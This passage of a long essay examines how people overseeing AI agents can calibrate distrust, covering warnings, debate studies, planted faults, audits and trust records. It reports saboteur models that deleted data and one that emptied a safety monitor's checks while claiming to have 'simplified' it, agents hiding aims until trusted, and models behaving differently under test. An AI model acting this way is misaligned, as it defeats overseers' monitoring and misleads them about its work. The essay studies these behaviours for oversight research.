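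A lower threshold for objecting could explain the standard warning's entire effect. A person with a *d′* of about 2.8 would catch 64% of the slightly faulty responses while rejecting fewer than one in 100 sound ones. With a lower threshold, the same person would catch 81% and reject about 3%, which matches the table. Lowering the threshold further to catch 89% would mean rejecting about 6% of the sound responses, or two in 36. The tailored group caught 89% and rejected none, which suggests that specific warnings raised sensitivity, although a difference of two answers could easily be due to chance.

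Blanchard and colleagues describe similar evidence from an experiment in three domains. People who learned where an AI system tends to fail became better at verifying its errors and at relying on it when it was right.

Misinformation researchers have a more open dispute about the same question. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes two teams' studies of training that exposes people to manipulative tactics in advance. Both teams concluded that it made people more sceptical of all news, including true stories, and no better at telling true from false. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, then reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that the training did improve this ability. Stafford counts them among the method's proponents, but their analysis draws on much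 more evidence. The training also teaches people about particular tactics, so even this favourable result doesn't show that a general instruction to be suspicious would help.

One weakness of specific warnings is that people may trust them instead of checking. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), participants judged claims paired with images, some of them labelled as AI-made. They kept relying on the labels for AI-made images even when some of the labels were wrong. An overseer who gets warnings on her screen may stop reading whenever none appears.

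### Good work rejected

Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people trust a computer's advice less than its accuracy justifies. The opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, is also common and may be the usual starting point with today's AI. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people began by relying heavily on an AI adviser and cut back only after evidence that it was wrong. They also trusted it more than a human adviser (83% against 65%). A suspect stance could correct some of this excess trust, but it could also make people trust the AI too little.

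*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how too much suspicion can reduce accuracy. In this experiment, participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all of the AI's advice. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials, made up of 20.8% in which the advice was correct and 9.7% in which it was wrong. As a result, they were right at most 64% of the time.

Nobody had told these people to be suspicious, but the experiment compared several ways of presenting the advice, and some led to more overrides than others. With one presentation, people rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the right advice. With another, they rejected 35.4% and 22.6%. These rates correspond to a *d′* of about 0.31 and 0.38, so the group that caught more errors did so by rejecting more advice overall and was no better at telling wrong advice from right.

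Even people who do well overall can reject good help more often than they accept bad help. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with AI assistance. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct answer from the AI, and they abandoned a correct answer of their own because of the AI 1.7% of the time. The budget manager makes a mistake like the first when she sends back a sound budget. This takes up staff time, and the budget may come back worse.

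### Alarms that nobody answers

False alarms also cause alarm fatigue, in which people who hear too many begin to ignore even the real ones. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which users stopped noticing repeated warnings, though more slowly when the warnings' appearance varied. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's permission experiment may be another example, since nearly all the requests testers saw were harmless.

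Alarm fatigue can cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. In the budget example, the manager caught about 19 faults with the lower threshold and 14 with the higher one. If she gets tired and dismisses more than about a quarter of the lower threshold's alarms at random, she catches fewer faults than if she had used the higher threshold and checked every alarm properly. She also still has more alarms to deal with.

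### When one miss is catastrophic

People who favour suspicion can accept all of these drawbacks and still reply that some misses are worse than any number of false alarms. That reply is sound but incomplete. Suppose a hospital's AI agent makes 10,000 requests a year, one of them would destroy records worth $5 million, and checking a request costs $50. Checking them all costs $500,000. If the checks are certain to stop the bad request, they prevent a loss ten times as large as what the hospital spends.

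However, the saving depends on sensitivity. If tired reviewers stop only 5% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, the hospital spends $500,000 to avoid an expected loss of $250,000. The checks save money only if reviewers stop more than 10% of dangerous requests, and counting the useful work they wrongly refuse would raise that threshold. Refusing all 10,000 requests would be sure to stop the dangerous one, but it would also make the agent useless.

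High stakes are a better argument for suspecting particular actions than for suspecting everything the agent does. If only 200 of the 10,000 requests could delete or overwrite records, the hospital could spend $2,500 on each of them for the same money, enough to have someone run the command on a copy of the records first and see what disappears.

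## Do red teams and assigned critics do better than general distrust?

A red team's job is to find faults, and an organisation gives it a target, time to attack it and credit for whatever it breaks. This can achieve more than an overseer's general expectation that something is wrong, because it changes what people search for as well as how readily they object. However, researchers have tested devil's advocates, debates, audits and reviewers separately, and have seldom compared them with an overseer who was merely suspicious.

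Suppose the budget manager's company gives an internal auditor one day to find out how the agent could get the contractor line wrong without the manager noticing. The auditor might add a contractor late and see whether the total changes, or ask a team lead not to reply and then read what the memo says about the missing reply. These tests produce new evidence, which can raise sensitivity to the faults he is looking for, whereas a suspicious manager looks at the same budget as before with a lower threshold for raising an alarm.

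Software testers have worked this way for decades. Glenford Myers's 1979 textbook *The Art of Software Testing* defines testing as running a program with the intent of finding errors, so a test succeeds when it finds one. A programmer who hopes to show that the code works will tend to choose inputs it handles correctly. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, rerunning the supplied example was that kind of test, while entering a charge and an equal refund would have been an attempt to break the function.

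### Arguing a case on request

The easiest critic to assign is a devil's advocate, someone the group asks to argue against a plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared people in this role with people who really disagreed. She describes one experiment in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018). Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case and read what they took to be other people's arguments. Some encountered a dissenter who sincerely favoured a high award, and others encountered one whom the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. Both dissenters made the same arguments.

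Nemeth's earlier research had suggested that a devil's advocate mainly leads people to think of more reasons for what they already believe. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of the devil's advocate. In one version, participants knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position. In another, they knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and in the third, they did not know the advocate's view. Participants produced more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the three advocates.

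This is a problem for a company that wants to appoint a critic, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems. Nemeth and colleagues measured how well people thought after hearing dissent, not how many faults the dissenter found. An auditor who can point to two rows missing from a formula depends much less on seeming sincere than an advocate who only argues and needs others to take the argument seriously.

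Nemeth also thinks the role works better when more effort goes into it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she recommends spending several days writing pages on why a decision is wrong and then answering questions about them. She considers this about as close to real dissent as a group can get without a dissenter. Red teams do something fairly similar.

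Existing disagreement may help as well. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. Devil's advocates made groups less likely to keep backing a losing choice when the members had started with different preferences. Perhaps people in the role felt freer to press doubts they already had.

### Asking a better question

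An overseer can also argue against her own first impression. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments on reducing bias, one on how people judge evidence about social issues and another on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In the first, described in Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017), participants judged research on the death penalty. Some were told to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair. A manager will likewise get more help from a specific question, such as what the ledger would contain if the memo were false, than from a reminder to be careful.

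The premortem applies a similar idea to plans. Team members imagine that a project has already failed and write down why. Its best-known supporting figure is exaggerated. Klein writes in *Performing a Project Premortem* that 1989 research by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" by 30%. According to *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, participants gave about 30% more reasons, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

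Better evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which the same review describes. They split 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan for adding a new fuse to a torpedo. An expert panel judged the results. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams were also more likely to find the kind of risk that people had overlooked in the historical case behind the exercise.

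Finding a risk doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, which found an average of 17.8 reasons their games might fail. Excessive complexity was a common one, yet few teams simplified their designs. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted their own results in areas such as fantasy football and health goals. Premortems made people less confident but also more inclined to blame causes outside their control, and no more likely to try to improve the outcome.

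A budget manager could try this before opening the spreadsheet by imagining that the department has run out of money for contractors. She might then think of the contractors who had not signed yet, whom she would have missed by checking only the formulas and the ledger. But she might also blame the supplier's prices and never ask whether her own instruction was clear.

### Hearing both sides

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of considering the opposite with AI. Each of 192 people answered four hard questions, on subjects such as medicine and contract law, with help from a language model. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half first read arguments that a language model had written for both possible answers.

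Reading both arguments did not significantly change overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. The model alone scored 75%. People who read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. These readers also moved less towards the model's answer in general, with no clear sign that they had become better at knowing when to resist it. The arguments may therefore have worked partly like a general warning, by making people less deferential.

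Debate goes further by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers. Each tries to expose the other's errors, and a judge decides who is right. The hope is that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. The judge doesn't have to be suspicious of either side, because each debater has a reason to find fault with the other.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They typically assign it the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* says everyday use of a language model has the same structure. A manager who asks only the agent about its contractor line is in the judge's position, though the agent is right much more often than the consultant in these experiments.

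The early experiments were encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge arguments between human debaters about science-fiction stories that only the debaters had read. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two newer studies tested debate under harder conditions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with firm beliefs about COVID-19, half of them sceptical of the scientific consensus. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about little-known scientific and technological developments.

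| Accuracy of human judges | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues, AI debaters | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, AI debaters | 58% | 49% |

Debate is about ten points ahead in each study, but accuracy is much lower in the newer ones. This may be partly because judges in the first two studies could see which quotations really came from the story, so they had some evidence that no debater could fake. The questions also differed in difficulty.

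The result in the last row is weaker than it looks. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. But those percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and for a group that size, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Consultancy is also easy to beat. As *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) points out, this is probably because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The results from Rahman and colleagues show how much this matters. Their judges were right in about 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of sessions with an incorrect one. If *q* is the share of the time that the consultant is right, then

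judge's accuracy = 0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*)

This reaches debate's 70% when *q* is about 0.7. If judges respond to the arguments in the same way, a single adviser who is right more than about 70% of the time would serve them better than a debate. An agent that gets 98% of budget lines right is far above that level, so debating every line would make little sense. Debate is more promising for questions on which the agent may well be wrong or has a reason to mislead.

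Another argument for debate is that Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. If this continues to hold, debate should become more useful as agents get better at arguing. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which debate did best among four tests of oversight, but success in all four fell as the overseen system became stronger.

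Companies might want a cheaper AI model to judge debates, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Human judges did best when the researchers combined their separate votes, weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other gave no added benefit.

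### Planting faults

When a critic reports no faults, either there were none or the critic missed them. Planting faults is one way to find out which is more likely. Airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then notifies the screener that the weapon wasn't really in the bag.

Planted faults give an estimate of how many real ones get through:

share caught = planted faults caught / faults planted

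estimated number of real faults = real faults caught / share caught

Suppose the company plants 20 errors in a year's budgets, and the manager catches 14 of them (70%) along with 14 real errors. She has then probably missed about six of roughly 20 real errors. The estimate is rough, because with only 20 planted errors her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. It is still much better than asking her how confident she is. Dissanayake and colleagues found that confidence was almost no help in identifying who had missed a defect. But the planted errors must resemble the real ones, because a manager who catches every planted formula error may still be unable to spot altered notes.

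Planting faults may also keep people alert by making faults less rare. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, bursts of frequent targets helped searchers but also increased false alarms, so the bursts probably made people more willing to report a target without making them better at recognising one. Planted faults may do the same for a manager who has become less willing to raise an alarm after a year of clean budgets, but they won't show her where else to look.

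### An audit with planted saboteurs

Before releasing a model, Anthropic audits it for signs that it would act against its developers or users. The company has planted entire models to test its auditors. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) checked whether this audit would detect a model that was sabotaging Anthropic's own work.

They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. They created three saboteurs by telling a model to sabotage Anthropic, then training copies on its responses with the instructions removed. One of the three was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turned against Anthropic after seeing it behave unethically. The saboteurs sometimes deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers, mainly when the work concerned Anthropic. The set also included two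 benign models.

An automated auditing agent then tested all five models, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It changed the monitor's code so that the lists of warning signs came back empty, then reported that it had "simplified the risk detector" and fixed the problem. The code changes made it clear that the monitor could no longer detect anything, but an overseer who read only the report could easily have approved the repair.

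The auditing agent alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on single transcripts, but it left this out of its overall report on the other two, and their average scores looked much like those of the benign models. Bowman caught those two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour. The saboteurs were hard to spot partly because even the benign models misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic had released. Compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out without human help.

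This is good evidence that the audit can catch sabotage that a model doesn't try to hide. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their actions from auditors. A model would be much harder to catch if its sabotage looked like honest mistakes, or if it behaved well whenever it recognised a test. Five models is also a small sample, though tossing a coin for each would get all five right only about once in 32 attempts. Bowman knew he was looking for saboteurs, and nobody without that assignment reviewed the same transcripts, so the study can't show how much the assignment itself helped.

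### When reviewers are not enough

Assigned critics can also fail. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found this in teams made up entirely of AI agents. In one task, a project manager agent and eight programmer agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it could not do both. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 people at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

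A single agent usually gave more weight to catching sepsis than a team did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. For four other Claude models, the gap ranged from about 1 to 36 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer to approve each programmer's work. They tried separate reviewers, peer review among the programmers, and review by the project manager. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, though not for every model. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the project manager set out the safety requirements.

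The main cause seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software and to discover that it would harm patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams in the sepsis task. They accounted for less of the gap in a second task, in which agents built a news recommender.

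Unlike the reviewers, the safety lead was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. It was no more hostile to the other agents than the reviewers were. A company that adds a reviewer for every document its agents produce may likewise find that nobody has checked the documents as a whole.

Because the study's two goals conflicted, the safer software generally caught more sepsis by treating more patients, at greater cost. Much of the improvement came from a lower threshold for treatment. That may be the right choice when a missed case is fatal, but it doesn't show that a safety lead makes a team better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. The study also used only Claude models and had no human overseers, so its lessons for a manager and her agent are indirect.

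### Leaving the suspicion to someone else

A separate critic could let the manager keep treating her agent as a partner. She can explain what she means by "committed spending" and answer the agent's questions, while the auditor tries to get a false figure past her. This should work best when the auditor has records that the agent can't edit, covers the whole process and can hold up a budget until somebody fixes it. These conditions are inferred from research on debates, audits and agent teams, since none of it measured whether the working relationship stayed cooperative.

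Popular Science's *Does playing devil's advocate do more harm than good?* describes a 2014 study in which people assigned to give others negative feedback felt their sense of belonging was threatened. An auditor who faults the agent's budgets could feel the same, because they are also criticising the manager who approved them. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group weighs a plan against a rival plan based on different assumptions. The groups with devil's advocates produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

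The manager may also check less because she knows there is an auditor, just as the agents in teams left problems to one another. To prevent this, the company could make her responsible for catching honest errors and misread instructions, and the auditor responsible for catching false reports and altered records.

Whether an auditor is worth the money depends largely on how many budgets each audit covers. Suppose a two-day audit costs $1,600 and has an even chance of exposing a deception that affects one budget in 10,000. If the audit covers a single budget, the deception would have to cost $32 million for the audit to pay for itself. If it covers an agent that drafts budgets for 400 departments, the audit costs $4 per budget and pays for itself once a deception costs $80,000. But an audit of the agent is unlikely to reveal that one manager meant something different from the agent by "committed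 spending", so she still has to read her own budget.

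## Can an agent's record tell an overseer how far to trust it?

A manager who has used a budget agent for a year can base her trust on its record instead of a default assumption. The record is a good guide to mistakes that are common and soon discovered, but a much weaker guide to rare failures. A clean record also does almost nothing to rule out the possibility that the agent would behave well only until it had a reason not to.

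### Two ways to be wrong

In *Can AI Make the Team?*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argues that people can trust AI too much or too little. He says it has had too much influence on people making sentencing decisions, while some doctors have discounted its advice too heavily.

As with warnings, researchers need to measure both the share of wrong outputs that people accept and the share of right outputs that they reject. Yet much research still relies on asking people how much they trust the system overall, according to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026). The paper treats calibration as a relationship between trust and capability that changes as people gain experience.

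A third measure is whether trust follows reliability from task to task. Suppose the agent fills in 100 payroll lines and gets 99 right, then fills in 100 contractor lines and gets 79 right. Two managers both correctly estimate that it is right 89% of the time, so they would look equally well calibrated on a questionnaire. Each has time to check 100 lines and catches 70% of the faults in the lines she checks. The first manager checks 50 lines of each kind and finds about eight of the 22 faults. The second checks every contractor line and finds about 15.

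According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers usually vary how trustworthy a system is and count how often people follow it, which measures reliance rather than trust. Dhanorkar and colleagues add that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, so the results may not apply to real work.

### When a reviewer makes the result worse

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In most of them, an AI system gave advice and a person made the final decision. People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

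The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI managed 73%, and together they reached 69%. With pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

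Some arithmetic shows how demanding this is. On a question with two possible answers, rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other one. If the AI is right a share *p* of the time, then

joint accuracy = *p* × (1 − share of right answers rejected) + (1 − *p*) × share of wrong answers rejected

This is higher than *p* only if

share of wrong answers rejected / share of right answers rejected > *p* / (1 − *p*)

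To avoid making results worse by overriding an AI that is right 73% of the time, a person has to reject its wrong answers at no less than 2.7 times the rate of its right ones. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the ratio has to be at least 49. The budget manager with the higher alarm threshold queried 69% of faulty lines and 6.7% of sound ones, a ratio of only about ten, so she would make the budget worse if she replaced every suspicious figure with her own guess. Instead, she checks the ledger before she changes anything, so a false alarm takes up her time but doesn't introduce an error.

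The average from Vaccaro and colleagues is therefore a reason not to overrule an AI system on instinct, but a much weaker reason not to check its work. It also gives every error the same weight, whereas a hospital might accept slightly lower accuracy to have fewer catastrophes. The AI systems studied are now old, and as newer ones outperform people at more tasks, the unfavourable case probably becomes more common.

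### Confidence scores and explanations

Designers have often tried to improve calibration by having the AI state its confidence or explain its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. This result is an average over many designs, so a particular confidence score could still be useful, especially if the AI is wrong more often when it reports low confidence.

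An explanation has to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but many make both more convincing. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found signs of this with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and shows a running log of its actions. They ran three studies with 12 people each.

In the first study, participants gave the agent everyday tasks and tried to catch its errors. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained two.

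The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary built around the task's specification. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by citing the agent's "reasonable" process. A manager could make the same mistake after reading a log showing that the agent opened the ledger, emailed the team leads and filled in the spreadsheet in a sensible order.

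For the third study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. The study had only 12 participants, too few to reliably detect a moderate gain in accuracy. But faster checking and greater confidence would make even a poor interface popular. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that confidence was a poor guide for the programmers they studied.

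### Finding out who was right

Explanations may need feedback to be useful. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. In a typical study, people completed about 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

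Only ten of the 74 papers included groups that received feedback. When people had both explanations and feedback, the human-AI combination scored an estimated 0.30 standard deviations above the better of the human and the AI alone. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination scored an estimated 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two. Feedback made no clear difference when people had no explanations. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain these results.

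Jones and colleagues assigned a chatbot's record at random. In their third experiment, students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had told which answer to defend. On the first four questions, it defended the correct answer every time for some students and the wrong answer every time for others. On the fifth, it always defended a wrong answer, after the student had already answered correctly with 95% confidence on average. The table gives the share of students who switched to the chatbot's wrong answer.

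| The chatbot's record on the first four questions | Students who had learned the correct answers | Students who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

When students received feedback, the chatbot's record strongly affected how readily they followed it. Without feedback, they followed a chatbot that had misled them on four occasions about as readily as one that had always been right, with no significant difference between the two.

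This is good evidence that people can calibrate their trust, but it also shows how calibration can go wrong. Students who had seen the chatbot get the first four questions right had good reason to trust it on the fifth, and two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer as a result. An agent that behaved well to be trusted later would benefit from the same kind of trust.

Their first experiment gives two more reasons for caution. The students were unsure about the fifth question, and 61% adopted the chatbot's answer even after seeing it get all four earlier questions wrong. When the researchers later asked why it had been wrong, students rated honest error 5.7 out of 7 on average and deliberate misleading 5.9, so they could hardly tell the two apart. They had learned that the chatbot was unreliable, but not whether it was mistaken or working against them, which is the question on which the partner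 and suspect stances differ.

### Thinking before looking

Another approach is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they see the AI's answer or deliberately slows them down in some other way. Buçinca and colleagues studied it for AI advice in 2021. The budget manager could try it by writing down what she expects contractors to cost before she opens the agent's spreadsheet. A figure $40,000 below her own would then be hard to overlook, but it might seem plausible if she saw it first.

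The overseer's estimate is valuable because it doesn't depend on the agent's. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments reliably improves on both. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems beat either alone, because they made different mistakes that cancelled out. Someone who reads the AI's diagnosis first may repeat its mistakes.

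In *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, Yang and Ma (2026) object that cognitive forcing assumes people know when they are out of their depth. A finance manager may feel confident about a contract clause that only a lawyer could judge, and thinking harder about it will mostly make her surer of a bad answer. They propose that the AI system should intervene more when a question falls outside its user's expertise. In a pilot where the imagined user was an expert in language technology, the system intervened on one of 30 computing questions and on all 30 medical and legal ones. No people took part, so the pilot did not test whether the interventions would improve decisions.

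### What 1,000 clean tasks can establish

Suppose the manager does everything right. She checks each task carefully, learns the correct answer every time and finds no failures in *n* tasks. The agent could still have a failure rate above zero and have been lucky. If the true rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with her record:

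(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound.

| Clean tasks | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 20 budgets without a failure, a failure rate of one in eight is still possible. After 1,000 clean tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. That is reassuring for a departmental budget, but much less so for the hospital whose agent makes 10,000 requests a year, since it would allow 30 failures a year. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 clean requests, which would take three years.

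The calculation also assumes that the manager would notice every failure. If she caught only 39% of silent defects, as the programmers did, 1,000 apparently clean tasks would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 0.8%. If she had checked only 200 of the 1,000, *n* would be 200.

For a record to justify trust, future tasks must also resemble past ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list all the action sequences open to an agent built for flexible use, let alone test them. A thousand budgets prepared without a problem are weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it first negotiates with a supplier. The agent itself may also change, because a company that installs a new model has a new agent, even if it keeps the old name. Experience with earlier models is still some evidence about the new one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) counts such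 experience as a reason to think that its newer models have no severe hidden misalignment, but lists the possibility of sudden change with scale among the argument's limitations.

### An agent that behaves well for now

The 3/*n* rule treats failures as accidents that could happen on any task. But an agent with hidden aims might choose when to fail. In that case, the number of tasks completed without failure matters much less than what such an agent would have done on them.

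Suppose the manager starts with a 1% chance that her agent is hiding bad aims. Bayes' rule gives the chance after a clean record:

new chance = 0.01 × *h* / (0.01 × *h* + 0.99 × *s*)

Here *h* is the probability that an agent with hidden aims would produce this record, and *s* is the probability that a sound agent would. For simplicity, let *s* be 1, so a sound agent never does anything that looks hostile.

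| What an agent with hidden aims would do | *h* for 1,000 clean tasks | Chance of hidden aims afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Look clean on every task | 1 | 1% |
| Slip visibly once in 1,000 tasks, on average | 0.37 | 0.37% |
| Slip visibly once in 100 tasks, on average | 0.00004 | 0.00004% |

If an agent with hidden aims would look clean on every task, the manager has learned nothing about its aims from a year's work. If it would slip once in 1,000 tasks, the probability of no slips is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the chance of hidden aims falls from 1% to about 0.37%. All three rows use the same 1,000 clean tasks. The results differ because each is based on a different assumption about how careful a hostile agent would be, and her record contains no evidence about that.

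Two overseers can agree on every entry in an agent's record and still reasonably disagree about whether to trust it. A manager who treats the agent as a partner may think any hidden aims would have shown by now, while one who treats it as a suspect may think they would stay hidden until it mattered. More clean entries won't settle the disagreement, because both managers expect them.

A spotless record can count slightly against an agent. Suppose that a sound agent accidentally does something that looks hostile once in 1,000 tasks on average, while an agent with hidden aims is careful never to. Over 1,000 tasks, the chance of a clean record is then 0.37 for the sound agent (*s*) and 1 for the agent with hidden aims (*h*), so a clean record raises the chance of hidden aims from 1% to 2.7%. Few managers should act on that, but it shows that an agent that makes no mistakes may still have bad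 aims.

Some tasks are much more informative than others. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 gave the agent a real opportunity to pursue any hidden aims, and that an agent with such aims would visibly take each opportunity half of the time. Such an agent would pass up all ten only about once in 1,000 times, so if the agent did pass them all up, the chance that it has hidden aims would fall to 0.001%. Those ten tasks would be more informative than the other 990 combined. An overseer could create such opportunities in a test, but this works only if the agent can't tell them from real ones.

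### Good behaviour in a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it may be under test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

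A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and a cautious model might do this during real work too. The figure also doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 has hidden aims. The important question is whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. If it behaves the same either way, it has what cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls evaluation invariance, and its test results remain good evidence however suspicious it is.

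Some evidence suggests that recent models act differently when they think they are being tested. In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model flagged 43% of transcripts as cases where awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

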